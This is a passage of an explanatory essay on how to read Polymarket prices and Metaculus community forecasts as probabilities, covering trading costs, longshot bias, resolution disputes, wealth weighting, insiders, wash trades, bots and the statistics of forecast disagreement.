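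The 9-cent figure for the 30–40 band comes from only 21 contracts, and the middle half of them had gaps from about 3 to 27 cents. Many of these contracts would have shown their last trade instead of a midpoint. Dubach's figures also date from before 28 April 2026, when Polymarket replaced its exchange software. Using only trade data, Qin and Yang estimated that a typical trade was 0.7 cents from the underlying price in crypto, 1.5 in politics and 1.6 in sports, which implies gaps of roughly 1.5 to 3 cents.

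A wide gap does not by itself make a price a bad forecast. Qin and Yang found lower (better) Brier scores where their estimated gaps were wider, and they suggest that obscure contracts attract specialists. The scores could equally be lower because those contracts were about easier questions, since a raw Brier score doesn't adjust for difficulty.

Polymarket charges only takers a fee, which per share is a rate multiplied by p(1−p), where p is the price. This is also the formula for event uncertainty, so the fee is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. At a rate of 0.05, a taker pays $1.25 in fees on 100 shares priced at 50 cents.

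Polymarket charged no fees before January 2026, then introduced them over three months, first for crypto, then for sports, then for everything else. On 20 November 2026 it changed the rates, for example lowering the rate for economics from the 0.05 listed in Polymarket's *Fees* to 0.01 and raising the rate for elections from 0.04 to 0.05. It charges no fee on geopolitics contracts.

The gap and the fee leave people with a range of beliefs no reason to trade immediately. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, an election trader pays about 41.2 cents to buy a Yes share and receives about 32.9 cents for selling one, after the fee. Someone who believes the probability is between 33% and 41% therefore gains nothing by trading at once. They could place their own order inside the gap without paying a fee, but many people won't bother. The displayed 37% is therefore best read as a range of about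 four points either way. Neither cost pushes the price in a particular direction.

### Locked-up money and hedging

A buyer's money stays in a contract until the contract resolves or the buyer sells their shares. Suppose a contract has a year to run, Polymarket pays no interest on the position, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A trader who is certain that the event won't happen will pay at most 96 cents for a No share, because 96 cents in a savings account would also grow to about a dollar. The Yes price can then stay at 4 cents even if everybody thinks the event is impossible.

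If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and a market takes a year to resolve, a trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance would pay at most 48 cents for either a Yes or a No share. They therefore have no reason to trade when the price is between 48 and 52 cents. The long wait makes prices in the middle of the range less precise and biases those near the ends, towards 4 cents for impossible events and 96 cents for certain ones. Over two weeks, the interest on a dollar is only about 0.15 cents.

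The evidence on whether locked-up money distorts prices is indirect. In some groups of contracts, only one can pay out, and Polymarket lets traders use the same money to back bets against several outcomes. If locked-up money were the main reason unlikely outcomes cost too much, the overpricing should be smaller in those groups. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that it wasn't smaller. But 67% of the purchases they studied were in crypto, where many contracts last only minutes and tying up money costs almost nothing. Locked-up money could still shift the price of a year-long contract by a few cents.

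Hedging is another reason a trader might buy shares at a price above their own estimate of the probability. An importer with $5 million might stand to lose $1 million if a tariff took effect, and think the chance of that is 30%. Yes shares would offset part of the loss, so with logarithmic utility the importer would buy some at any price below about 35 cents. If there were enough such buyers, the price would settle above the probability any of them assigned to the tariff.

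The same could happen without any hedgers if most traders would be poorer after the event, as with a war or a recession. It is unclear how often people use Polymarket as insurance. Most of its volume is in sports, crypto prices and elections, and few people need insurance against a football result, so hedging probably has little effect on the average contract. It could matter more for contracts on tariffs, interest rates and wars.

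### Overpriced longshots

Gamblers at racetracks have long paid too much for unlikely winners, a pattern that economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for it in 561 million purchases on Polymarket, worth $22.5 billion, between November 2022 and March 2026. They compared the price of each purchase with the share's final payout, even if the buyer had sold it earlier. Their result depends heavily on how they average the purchases.

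| Method of averaging | Return on shares under 10 cents | Payout minus price, same shares | Return on shares at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all purchases | −19.3% | −0.23 cents | +0.83% |
| Count every contract equally | −6.3% | +0.24 cents | +0.28% |
| Count every event equally | +4.1% | +0.20 cents | +0.39% |

An event here is a page that groups related contracts, such as "Presidential Election Winner 2024", which had one contract for each candidate. Longshots did worse on pages with many contracts and on the pages that attracted the most longshot money. Counting every contract equally gives more weight to the first group, and pooling gives more weight to the second. The pooled loss of 19.3% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

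In the middle row, the average percentage return is negative even though shares paid more than they cost on average, because percentage returns magnify errors on the cheapest shares. Suppose one contract sells at 1 cent and never pays, and another sells at 8 cents and pays 10 on average. The returns are −100% and +25%, which average −37.5%, while the differences between payout and price are −1 and +2 cents, which average +0.5 cents.

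For a reader who wants probabilities, the loss in cents matters more than the percentage loss. A loss of 0.23 cents, or 19.3% of the price, implies that the average longshot share cost about 1.2 cents and paid about 1 cent. That is a bad bet, but as a probability estimate the price is only about 0.2 percentage points too high. The overpricing is considerably worse in some subjects, such as politics, where the pooled loss was 46% and longshots paid out little more than half of what their prices implied.

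Qin and Yang think that ordinary traders overestimate unlikely outcomes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the losses among buyers at every level of experience, and also in contracts without fees, which suggests that neither inexperience nor trading costs alone explain them. Disagreement among traders with limited budgets would produce the same pattern even if nobody misjudged the odds, as in the example above, where the crowd's mean belief was 10% but the price was 17 cents. That explanation would also fit the underpricing of shares above 80 cents, but it is hard to test because Polymarket traders don't state their beliefs.

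### The chance of a disputed ruling

A price also includes the chance that UMA, the outside system that settles most Polymarket contracts, rules in an unexpected way. The probability of a Yes ruling is the chance that the event happens and UMA accepts that it did, plus the chance that it doesn't happen and UMA rules Yes anyway. Usually the ruling is almost certain to match what happened, so this probability is close to that of the event itself. When a contract's wording is vague, traders can be betting mainly on how UMA will rule.

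In June 2026, Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. Once the text of such an agreement is public, the price mostly measures how traders expect voters to interpret one word. If read as the probability of the event, a price of 50 cents would then imply maximum uncertainty, even though hardly anyone would still be unsure about the facts.

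EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (6 December 2026) described a contract on activity in wallets that the data company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. Two people had proposed resolving it as Yes, and other traders had challenged both proposals. Anyone reading the contract's price as a probability about Satoshi also has to trust Arkham's labels.

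After a second challenge, the two sides can argue for 24 to 48 hours on UMA's Discord server, and UMA's token holders then vote for about 48 hours. Polymarket can also publish "additional context" after trading has begun, which voters should consider. This context is not allowed to change the basic intent of the question, but it can change what traders think the question means, and therefore the price. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

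Ordinary contracts carry much less of this risk. Fan and colleagues searched for the first news report that satisfied the rules for each of 208 geopolitical events, such as the American strike on Iran in February 2026. The dates of those reports implied the same ruling as Polymarket's for 98% of the related contracts. Contracts that resolved Yes typically reached 95 cents, and stayed above 90, within about two minutes of the report, so traders saw little danger of a perverse ruling. However, Fan and colleagues chose events that a single report could settle and dropped those whose dates conflicted with the market, so disagreement is probably more common than 2% among vaguer contracts.

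The price just after an event gives a rough upper limit on the risk of a No ruling. If a contract trades at 97 cents when everyone knows the event has happened, that risk can't be much above 3%, because the 3-cent discount also covers a few days of waiting and the bid-ask gap. If it trades at 60 cents, traders are in doubt about the ruling. A researcher who wants to measure uncertainty about the event should use only prices from before the first qualifying news report.

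## Whose judgement does each number contain?

Metaculus gives every forecaster roughly the same weight, but counts recent forecasts more. On Polymarket, people who bet more money have more influence on the price.

Suppose three people consider the same question. One has 8 units of wealth and believes the probability is 90%. The other two have 1 unit each and believe 30%. If they all trade with logarithmic utility, the price is the mean of their beliefs weighted by wealth:

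(8 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.78

The median of the same three beliefs on Metaculus is 30%. The order of the forecasts does not affect it, because even the newest has only 45% of the weight.

Whether the price or the median is more accurate depends on whether the rich trader knows more than the other two. If the right probability is 90%, the price is off by 12 points and the median by 60. If it is 30%, the price is off by 48 points and the median is exactly right. If one of these two probabilities must be right, the price has the better expected Brier score when the rich trader has more than a 40% chance of being right. A trader who got rich by forecasting well probably has more than that chance, but one who got rich by buying bitcoin early may not, especially if the other two reached 30% independently.

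Trading also changes the weights over time. If the event doesn't happen, the rich trader's wealth falls from 8 units to 3.6, and the other two each go from 1 unit to 3.2. If the same three people held the same beliefs about the next contract, its price would be 52 cents instead of 78. A trader's wealth is therefore a kind of track record, but only if traders bet what they have won, because a bad forecaster can lose their whole Polymarket balance and deposit another million dollars the next day.

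### Do traders bet their politics?

Critics of election markets often object that traders don't resemble voters. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested whether this matters, using Kalshi's anonymised records of $338 million in election purchases between 4 October and 5 November 2024. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30.

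In Crane and Strumpf's model, the bias in a price is the product of two numbers: how overrepresented one side's money is, and how much a trader's politics affects their estimate. If Republicans have 70% of the money in a market but are half of the electorate, and they put Trump's chances 10 points higher than Democrats do, the price is 2 points too high. If traders' politics doesn't affect their estimates, the price is unbiased no matter who trades.

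The Kalshi records fit the unbiased case fairly well. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, but traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. This is consistent with what economists call the marginal-trader hypothesis, that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price, whatever the average trader thinks. Home area is a crude measure of politics, though, since a Trump supporter in a Democratic city counts as mostly a Democrat.

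PredictIt, another American exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract, which brings a market closer to one vote per person. Its daily Brier score for the 2024 presidential race was 0.219, worse than the 0.166 to 0.185 of four markets without such a limit. This is weak evidence that weighting by money improves accuracy, because it comes from a single election, and any market that gave Trump a higher chance was bound to score better once he won.

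### Who moves Polymarket prices?

The typical Polymarket user bets very little. In *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026), Pew Research Center took the latest 4,000 trades on each of ten popular events and followed the accounts behind them for six weeks. The 11,989 accounts that stayed active made a median of 46 trades, and the typical trade was worth $6.50. Accounts that mainly traded politics made a median of 13. Sampling from trades over-represents frequent traders, so the typical account is probably even less active.

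*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) used about 1.14 billion transaction records from 3.1 million wallets, the blockchain accounts through which people trade. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. This overstates their share of the judgement, because a firm that buys and sells the same shares all day adds to volume without having a view on the event. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the concentration among people higher than the concentration among wallets.

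Profits are just as concentrated. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders tended to post orders and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. So some of the profit comes from patient trading rather than knowledge of the event.

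Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School and his colleagues tried to separate skill from luck using the full trading history of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in 210,322 markets, worth $13.76 billion (*Information Leakage at Population Scale*, 2026). Their test randomly reverses the direction of an account's trades many times and checks how often the random versions earn as much as the account did. They classed 3.14% of accounts, about 54,000, as skilled. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that these accounts' trades predict later prices and final outcomes, and that their profits come from the majority's losses. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed the test, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, so large profits are a poor guide to skill.

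Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on geopolitical conflicts alone and found much less skill. They used 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts on deadline ladders, which are sets of contracts on one event that differ only in their deadlines. They split each account's profit into a part from betting on whether the event would happen and a part from betting on when. In at least five ladders, 71,133 accounts had bet on whether the event would happen. Of these, 5.0% made a profit from such bets that was significant at the 5% level, which is the share luck alone would produce. Between 1.4% and 3.8% of accounts seemed to have skill at timing, as did 7% to 11% of the most active accounts.

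The best-known case of one person's money affecting a price is the 2024 presidential election. Throughout that autumn, Trump's chance of winning was 5 to 10 points higher on American election markets than in the leading poll-based models. A French trader was betting heavily on Trump, and eventually won about $85 million. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that Polymarket's prices were probably the result of manipulation, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. The trader told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had paid for polls asking people whom they expected their neighbours to vote for, because he thought some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their own choice.

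On Metaculus, he would have had one vote. If his polls were good, weighting by money brought valuable private evidence into the price. But Trump's victory doesn't show whether they were good, since a candidate with a 50% chance wins half the time.

### Insiders

Some traders know the outcome before the public does. In April 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission took action against an active-duty soldier for using classified intelligence to trade a Polymarket contract about the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize.

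Six new accounts reportedly earned about $1.2 million by betting on the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, mostly through a contract for a strike by that date. The contract had traded at 7 cents a day earlier. At that price, a stake of about $90,000 could have made $1.2 million. So the price gave little warning a day ahead, even if the account holders already knew the plan.

Gomez-Cram and his colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and became inactive after it. These accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, according to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*. But the researchers concluded that such trading was confined to too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. Akey and colleagues also doubt that inside information explains the biggest winners' profits.

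The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a campaign group, found in *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) that long shots in military markets won 52% of the time, far more often than their prices implied. Insider trading could explain this, but so could a few surprising events that each settled many contracts. The strike on Iran alone settled 18 contracts as Yes.

An insider's trade usually makes the price a better forecast by pushing it towards the truth. But a jump from 10 to 60 cents caused by one leak is not a change in the crowd's judgement. Fan and colleagues tested whether recent buying by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing helped to predict that an event would happen within three days. This buying didn't improve the prediction once they took the current price into account.

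### Wash trades

Wash trading means trading with yourself, usually through several accounts, to make a market look busier than it is. Researchers at Columbia University flagged about 14% of 1.26 million Polymarket wallets and attributed 45% of sports trading and 17% of election trading to wash trades (Fortune, 2025).

Fan and colleagues applied the Columbia method to conflict markets. Each account starts with a score equal to the share of its trading in markets where it ended up holding nothing. Its new score is the average of that number and the mean score of the accounts it trades with, and this repeats until the scores settle. Two accounts that trade only with each other and always end up holding nothing both score 1. A day trader who also ends up holding nothing but trades with people whose scores average 0.1 gets 0.55. Trades between two accounts that both score above a threshold count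 as wash trades.

The method flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the conflict markets. That may be an underestimate, because Fan and colleagues calculated scores only within those markets and could have missed traders who wash trade mainly in sports. Wash trades matter most to researchers who weight prices by volume, because these trades add weight to a price without reflecting anyone's opinion. They can also create a false last price.

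### Who forecasts on Metaculus?

Metaculus forecasters also choose whether to take part, and Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes. Neither site tries to match the public's age, sex or politics. Unlike Polymarket, Metaculus has no large traders to correct a shared bias. If most forecasters on a question about AI policy come from the same professional circle, the median will reflect that circle's views.

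Few people forecast regularly on Metaculus. In the Metaculus Cup, only 51 of 551 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions in summer 2025, and 42 of 539 did so that autumn. The whole site averages about 142 predictions per question, including revisions. Popular questions raise that average, so many others must have far fewer.

A small crowd on Metaculus can forecast well if its members know the subject, but its median can move a long way when one or two of them change their minds. On Polymarket, the price of a contract with many small traders may depend on a few large ones. The number of participants on either site is therefore a poor guide to how many people's judgements shape the headline number.

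### How many of the forecasters are human?

Metaculus leaves bots out of its combined forecasts by default and labels any forecasts that include them. That rule now excludes some very good forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot run by Metaculus came 23rd of 539 in the autumn 2025 Cup, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. A more elaborate AI system from the company Preseen came third that spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen.

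Metaculus also compares bots with its professional forecasters, people with excellent records whom it pays to forecast. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

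Forecasts can contain AI judgement even when bots are excluded, because people can ask a model for a probability and enter it themselves. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Forecasters therefore have a good reason to use one, though how many do is unknown.

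AI forecasts are hard to spot. For his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 5% to 10%. Anyone who entered an AI system's answer on Metaculus would look like a careful human forecaster. If 20 forecasters consult the same model, their answers are much less independent than 20 separate judgements, and taking the median can't correct an error they all share.

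Polymarket allows automated trading. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, examined 1.65 billion trades made by 2.35 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026 for *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026). It classed a wallet as automated if, in any month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of wallets met this test, but they made 63% of the trades and traded 28% of the money. These shares include all the trades of any wallet that passed in at least one month. Counting only the months in which each wallet passed lowers them to 56.5% and 23.9%.

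| Time left before the contract settled | Money traded | Automated wallets' share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | $5.1 billion | 55.3% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | $1.4 billion | 31.1% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | $16.2 billion | 26.1% |
| 1 day to 1 week | $3.5 billion | 19.3% |
| Over 1 week | $3.9 billion | 16.2% |

The Polymarket contracts most like Metaculus questions are those with more than a week to run, and people still account for most of the money traded on them. But automated wallets may influence the displayed probability more than these shares suggest, because that probability is normally the midpoint between waiting buy and sell orders. A program can post both kinds of order all day and set the midpoint even if few people trade with it.

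Other definitions of a bot give different answers. Bloomberg counted any wallet that averaged at least 50 trades per active day, or made at least 1,000 trades in all, according to The Edge Singapore. That rule would classify as bots all of the 11% of accounts in Pew's sample that made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks. However, a keen person could reach that total with 24 trades a day. Bitquery's test is stricter and misses slower programs.

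None of these figures measures AI trading, because a program that copies the latest bitcoin price into its orders needs no AI, and a person who follows a language model's advice by hand looks like any other trader. One individual case comes from the founder of an AI forecasting company, who told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

### Can the two crowds copy each other?

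While Metaculus hides the Community Prediction on a new question, forecasters can still look up the same event on Polymarket. They may also come across Polymarket's odds in the news, since Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would show them in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*. Polymarket traders can also read the Community Prediction for free and trade on any difference between it and the market price.

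A Metaculus median can move noticeably even if only a modest share of forecasters copy Polymarket's price. Suppose users' independent forecasts are spread evenly from 8% to 52%, with a median of 30%, while Polymarket's price is 50 cents. If a quarter of forecasters then copy that price, the median rises to about 37%. If more than half do, the median is exactly 50%, and the match between the two sites is no evidence that forecasters independently reached the same probability.

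AI systems may copy prices too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 between market prices and forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but a correlation that high suggests the model's forecasts contain little independent judgement. Somebody who asks such a model for a probability and enters it on Metaculus may be copying Polymarket without knowing it.

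Metaculus forecasters and Polymarket traders can agree without copying each other, because both groups read the same news and data. In spring 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 34% chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather put the chance at 28%, using European satellite data that was also available to any trader.

Shared information reduces the value of having both a Metaculus forecast and a Polymarket price. If each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still typically wrong by about 9.5. Metaculus forecasts are most likely to be independent of Polymarket on questions that Polymarket doesn't list, but those questions have no Polymarket price for comparison. When both sites cover an event, Metaculus forecasts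 made before the Polymarket contract opened are the best evidence of independent judgement.

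## What does the spread of forecasters' probabilities tell us?

An average forecast of 50% can come from ten people who all say 50%, or from five who say 10% and five who say 90%. Metaculus publishes enough data to distinguish these cases. Researchers can also fit a Beta curve to the spread of forecasts, but whether the curve describes uncertainty about the probability itself depends on why the forecasters disagree.

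### Turning forecasts into a curve

To build a forecast histogram, a researcher takes all the standing forecasts on a question at one moment, sorts them into 100 bins of one percentage point each, and divides the count in each bin by the total. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, got their 100-bin histograms directly from Metaculus's API, which lets programs download the site's data.

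The simplest way to fit a Beta distribution is to match the histogram's mean, m, and its variance, v. A Beta distribution with mean m has variance m(1−m)/(α+β+1). Setting this equal to v gives

α + β = m(1−m)/v − 1

Multiplying this sum by m gives α, and multiplying it by 1−m gives β. The larger the sum, the narrower the curve.

For example, if a crowd's forecasts have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, the variance is about 0.032, α+β is about 5.5 and the fitted curve is about Beta(1.6, 3.8). Someone who started with no idea how a coin was bent and then saw three or four tosses would have a curve about as wide.

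The two crowds from the start of this section give much more extreme results.

| | Ten people say 50% | Five say 10%, five say 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| α + β | infinite | 0.56 |
| α and β | no finite values | 0.28 each |
| Shape | a spike at 50% | a U, highest at 0% and 100% |

The U-shaped curve describes the divided crowd poorly. About 58% of the area under the curve lies below 10% or above 90%, where nobody forecast anything, including about 30% below 1% or above 99%. Matching the mean and variance doesn't guarantee that the curve resembles the histogram. Dai and colleagues, who use such histograms to train a program that corrects AI forecasts, combine five Beta curves and require every α and β to be above 1, so the combined curve for a divided crowd can have two humps instead of a U shape.

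### Choices that change the curve

How much forecasters appear to disagree can depend on when a researcher samples their forecasts. Suppose everyone in a crowd says 30%, then news arrives and everyone who reads it changes to 80%. When half of them have updated, the histogram has two equal peaks and the fitted curve is roughly Beta(1.6, 1.3), but only because the other half haven't returned to the site. Nobody disagrees about what the news means, and a week later the histogram may be a single spike at 80%. A histogram from the period when Metaculus hides the Community Prediction contains independent judgements, but usually few of them.

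Recency weights matter just as much. If the five people who say 90% in the divided crowd are also the most recent forecasters, they have 75% of the total weight under Metaculus's published weights. Weighting then raises the mean from 50% to 70%, and the Community Prediction, which is a weighted median, is 90%. It also lowers the variance from 0.16 to 0.12 and changes the fitted curve from Beta(0.28, 0.28) to Beta(0.52, 0.22).

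MetaculR (2022), a package for the statistics language R, reports a crowd's mean and median both with and without these weights. According to christian in *Updates to Metaculus API*, the API now labels the Community Prediction "recency_weighted", and the same update removed a field with an unweighted version. Anyone who downloads a histogram should therefore check whether its bins count people or add up their weights.

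With few forecasters, the variance is only a rough estimate. If forecasts follow a Beta(3,2) distribution, for which α+β is 5, fitting a beta distribution to ten of them can easily give a sum of 2 or 15. If four people all enter 60%, the variance is zero and the fitted sum is infinite.

Rounding has a smaller effect on the average question, but it distorts the spread when forecasts are close together. Research cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that typical forecasters favour multiples of 10%, while superforecasters often use single percentage points. Two people who believe 64% and 66% may enter 60% and 70%, which turns a gap of 2 points into one of 10. Two who believe 56% and 64% may both enter 60%, which removes a gap of 8 points. Binning has a similar effect at the ends of the scale, where forecasts of 0.2% and 0.9% both fall into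 the lowest bin.

The variance is very sensitive to outliers. If nineteen people say 10% and one person means to enter 9% but enters 90%, the standard deviation is 17 percentage points. Without the slip it would be about 0.2 points. The slip doesn't change the median, but it does affect any curve fitted to the variance.

### Dividing up event uncertainty

For any crowd, the event uncertainty at the mean forecast has two parts:

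m(1−m) = average of p(1−p) + variance of p

Let p be a forecaster's probability and m the average of p across forecasters. The average of p(1−p) is m minus the average of p², and the variance of p is the average of p² minus m². Adding them cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m².

For the crowd that agrees on 50%, the equation is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the divided crowd, it is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Event uncertainty at the mean is the same for both crowds, but in the divided crowd, 64% of it comes from disagreement about which way the event will go. Each person in that crowd thinks the outcome is fairly predictable.

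The 0.16 describes differences between forecasters, which are not necessarily the part of the uncertainty that better knowledge would remove. For the bent coin, the spread was that part, because it described one person's doubt about the coin's bias. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but that doesn't show that the two spreads mean the same thing.

Ten people who all say 50% might be forecasting the flip of a bent coin they know nothing about. A histogram of their forecasts would show a single spike, but a third of their uncertainty about the flip comes from not knowing the coin's bias.

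### Why forecasters disagree

Dai and colleagues treat people's forecasts as noisy samples from the true distribution of the event's probability. If that is right, the histogram of forecasts approximates that distribution, and fitting a curve to it measures uncertainty about the probability directly. But it is hard to see why people's forecasts would be distributed that way. A person who is unsure whether the right probability is 20% or 60% enters a number in between, rather than picking one of the two at random. If everyone else is unsure in the same way, they also enter numbers in between.

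Alternatively, there may be one right probability, which each forecaster estimates with some error. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses such a model. The spread then measures how inaccurate individual forecasters are. If their errors are independent, the average of a large crowd is much more accurate than individual members, so the same histogram implies a much narrower curve.

The table below uses a hundred forecasters whose probabilities have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 18 points. The last row adds an error that all the forecasters share, typically 10 points. A shared error shifts the whole histogram without widening it, so nobody can detect it from the data.

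| Assumption about the forecasts | Typical error of the mean as an estimate of the probability | α + β of the matching curve |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the distribution of the probability | 18 points | 5.5 |
| One right probability plus independent errors | 1.8 points | 650 |
| The same, plus a shared error of 10 points | 10 points | 19 |

Strictly, the first row gives the width of the assumed distribution, because on that view there is no single correct probability to compare the mean with.

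Some shared error is almost inevitable because, as *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* notes, people who judge the same incomplete evidence will tend to be wrong in the same direction. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured this tendency in data on 6,608 forecasters and 497 resolved questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors had been independent.

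Some of that is due to hard questions, which everybody tends to get wrong. After allowing for question difficulty and each person's accuracy, forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were still wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. Metaculus forecasters can also see the group's forecast once the site reveals the Community Prediction, so a narrow histogram is weaker evidence after that than before.

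### Different information and different readings

People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), Satopää and colleagues assume that all forecasters start from the same background probability, see different evidence, and report the correct probability given their own evidence. In this model, everyone is calibrated, and forecasts differ only because forecasters have different information.

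Suppose an event has a background probability of 50%, and either of two independent clues alone would raise it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If half the crowd knows one clue and half knows the other, everyone forecasts 75% and the forecasts have no spread. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%, so the crowd's forecast is 15 points too low even though everyone agrees.

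A crowd split evenly between 10% and 90% is hard to interpret. If the two halves have independent evidence of equal strength pointing in opposite directions, someone with all the evidence would say 50%. If instead the people who say 90% know everything the others know and have also read this morning's news, someone with all the evidence would say 90%. Both situations produce the same spread of forecasts. Satopää and colleagues point out that a combined forecast generally can't match one made with everybody's evidence, because the person combining the forecasts sees only the probabilities.

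In this model, disagreement can be a good sign. Forecasters who know only the background probability all give the same forecast, and their forecasts spread out as they learn different things.

The model's weakness is that it can explain almost any disagreement. It treats two people who read the same article but use it differently as having different information, as does the more general version in *Partial Information Framework* (2015). The model also assumes that everybody is calibrated, but Metaculus users in Hoga and Lehmann's data overestimated the probability of events that could happen at any moment. The spread therefore probably comes partly from different information and partly from error.

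Forecasters' probabilities may also differ because they interpret the question differently. Metaculus asked whether Russia would order a general mobilisation by 1 January 2023. The definitions in the rules differed from the usual meaning of the term and didn't account for the partial mobilisation that Russia eventually ordered. Two forecasters who agreed about what Russia was likely to do could have entered 90% and 10% because only one of them thought a partial mobilisation would count. Metaculus warns that such differences in interpretation make the forecasts less informative, and it did not resolve this question as Yes or No.

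When forecasters' probabilities differ because they interpret a question's wording differently, an official clarification should narrow the spread even if nothing relevant has happened in the world. This is one of the few causes of spread that readers can check, by reading the comments and comparing the histograms from before and after the clarification.

### Why the outcome can't settle it

If an event's probability comes from a Beta distribution, the chance of Yes is the distribution's mean, α/(α+β), whatever its width. Beta(3,2) and Beta(30,20) both give 60%, so you can't tell from the event's outcome which of the two is right.

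Outcomes from more questions don't reveal the spread as long as each question has its own probability. In a thousand unrelated questions, about 600 would resolve Yes under either curve. Dai and colleagues showed this with 30,000 invented questions. For one group, they drew the probabilities from Beta(50, 10), which has a mean of 83%. A program that learned only from the outcomes estimated the mean at 78%, which is fairly close, but its curve, Beta(1.4, 0.4), was far too wide.

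They add that unlimited samples would in theory reveal the right curve. That requires several outcomes that share one probability, like repeated tosses of one coin. If two events shared a probability drawn from Beta(3,2), both would happen 40% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Beta(30,20). An election or an invasion gives only one outcome.

The same program recovered the curves well when Dai and colleagues added simulated human forecasts, which they had created by drawing 1,000 samples from the correct curve. The experiment therefore shows that human forecasts would help if they were samples from the correct curve, but it doesn't test whether real forecasts are.

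### What economic surveys found

Decades before Metaculus existed, economists often used disagreement between forecasters to measure how uncertain the economy was. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) checked this practice using an American survey of professional forecasters. Each respondent gave a single forecast for inflation and the probability that inflation would fall in each of several ranges. The spread of the single forecasts shows disagreement, while the width of each person's distribution shows how unsure that person was. The paper found that disagreement usually understated the uncertainty the forecasters reported.

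Metaculus collects only a single forecast from each person on a yes/no question. If it also asked people how far they expected their forecast to move within a month, researchers could run the same check.

*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) explains why disagreement understates uncertainty. In its model, uncertainty equals disagreement, measured as the variance across forecasts, plus the variance that forecasters expect from future shocks that will affect all of them. Suppose that inflation forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the typical common shock is 0.1 points, total uncertainty is 0.32 points, and disagreement is a good guide to it. If the typical shock is 1 point, total uncertainty is 1.04 points, and disagreement misses most of it. Disagreement is therefore most useful in calm times and over short horizons, when common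 shocks tend to be small.

Forecasters' probabilities on a yes/no question, such as whether there will be a war next year, may be close together because the forecasters have all read the same reports. They might still all change their forecasts sharply if troops began to move.

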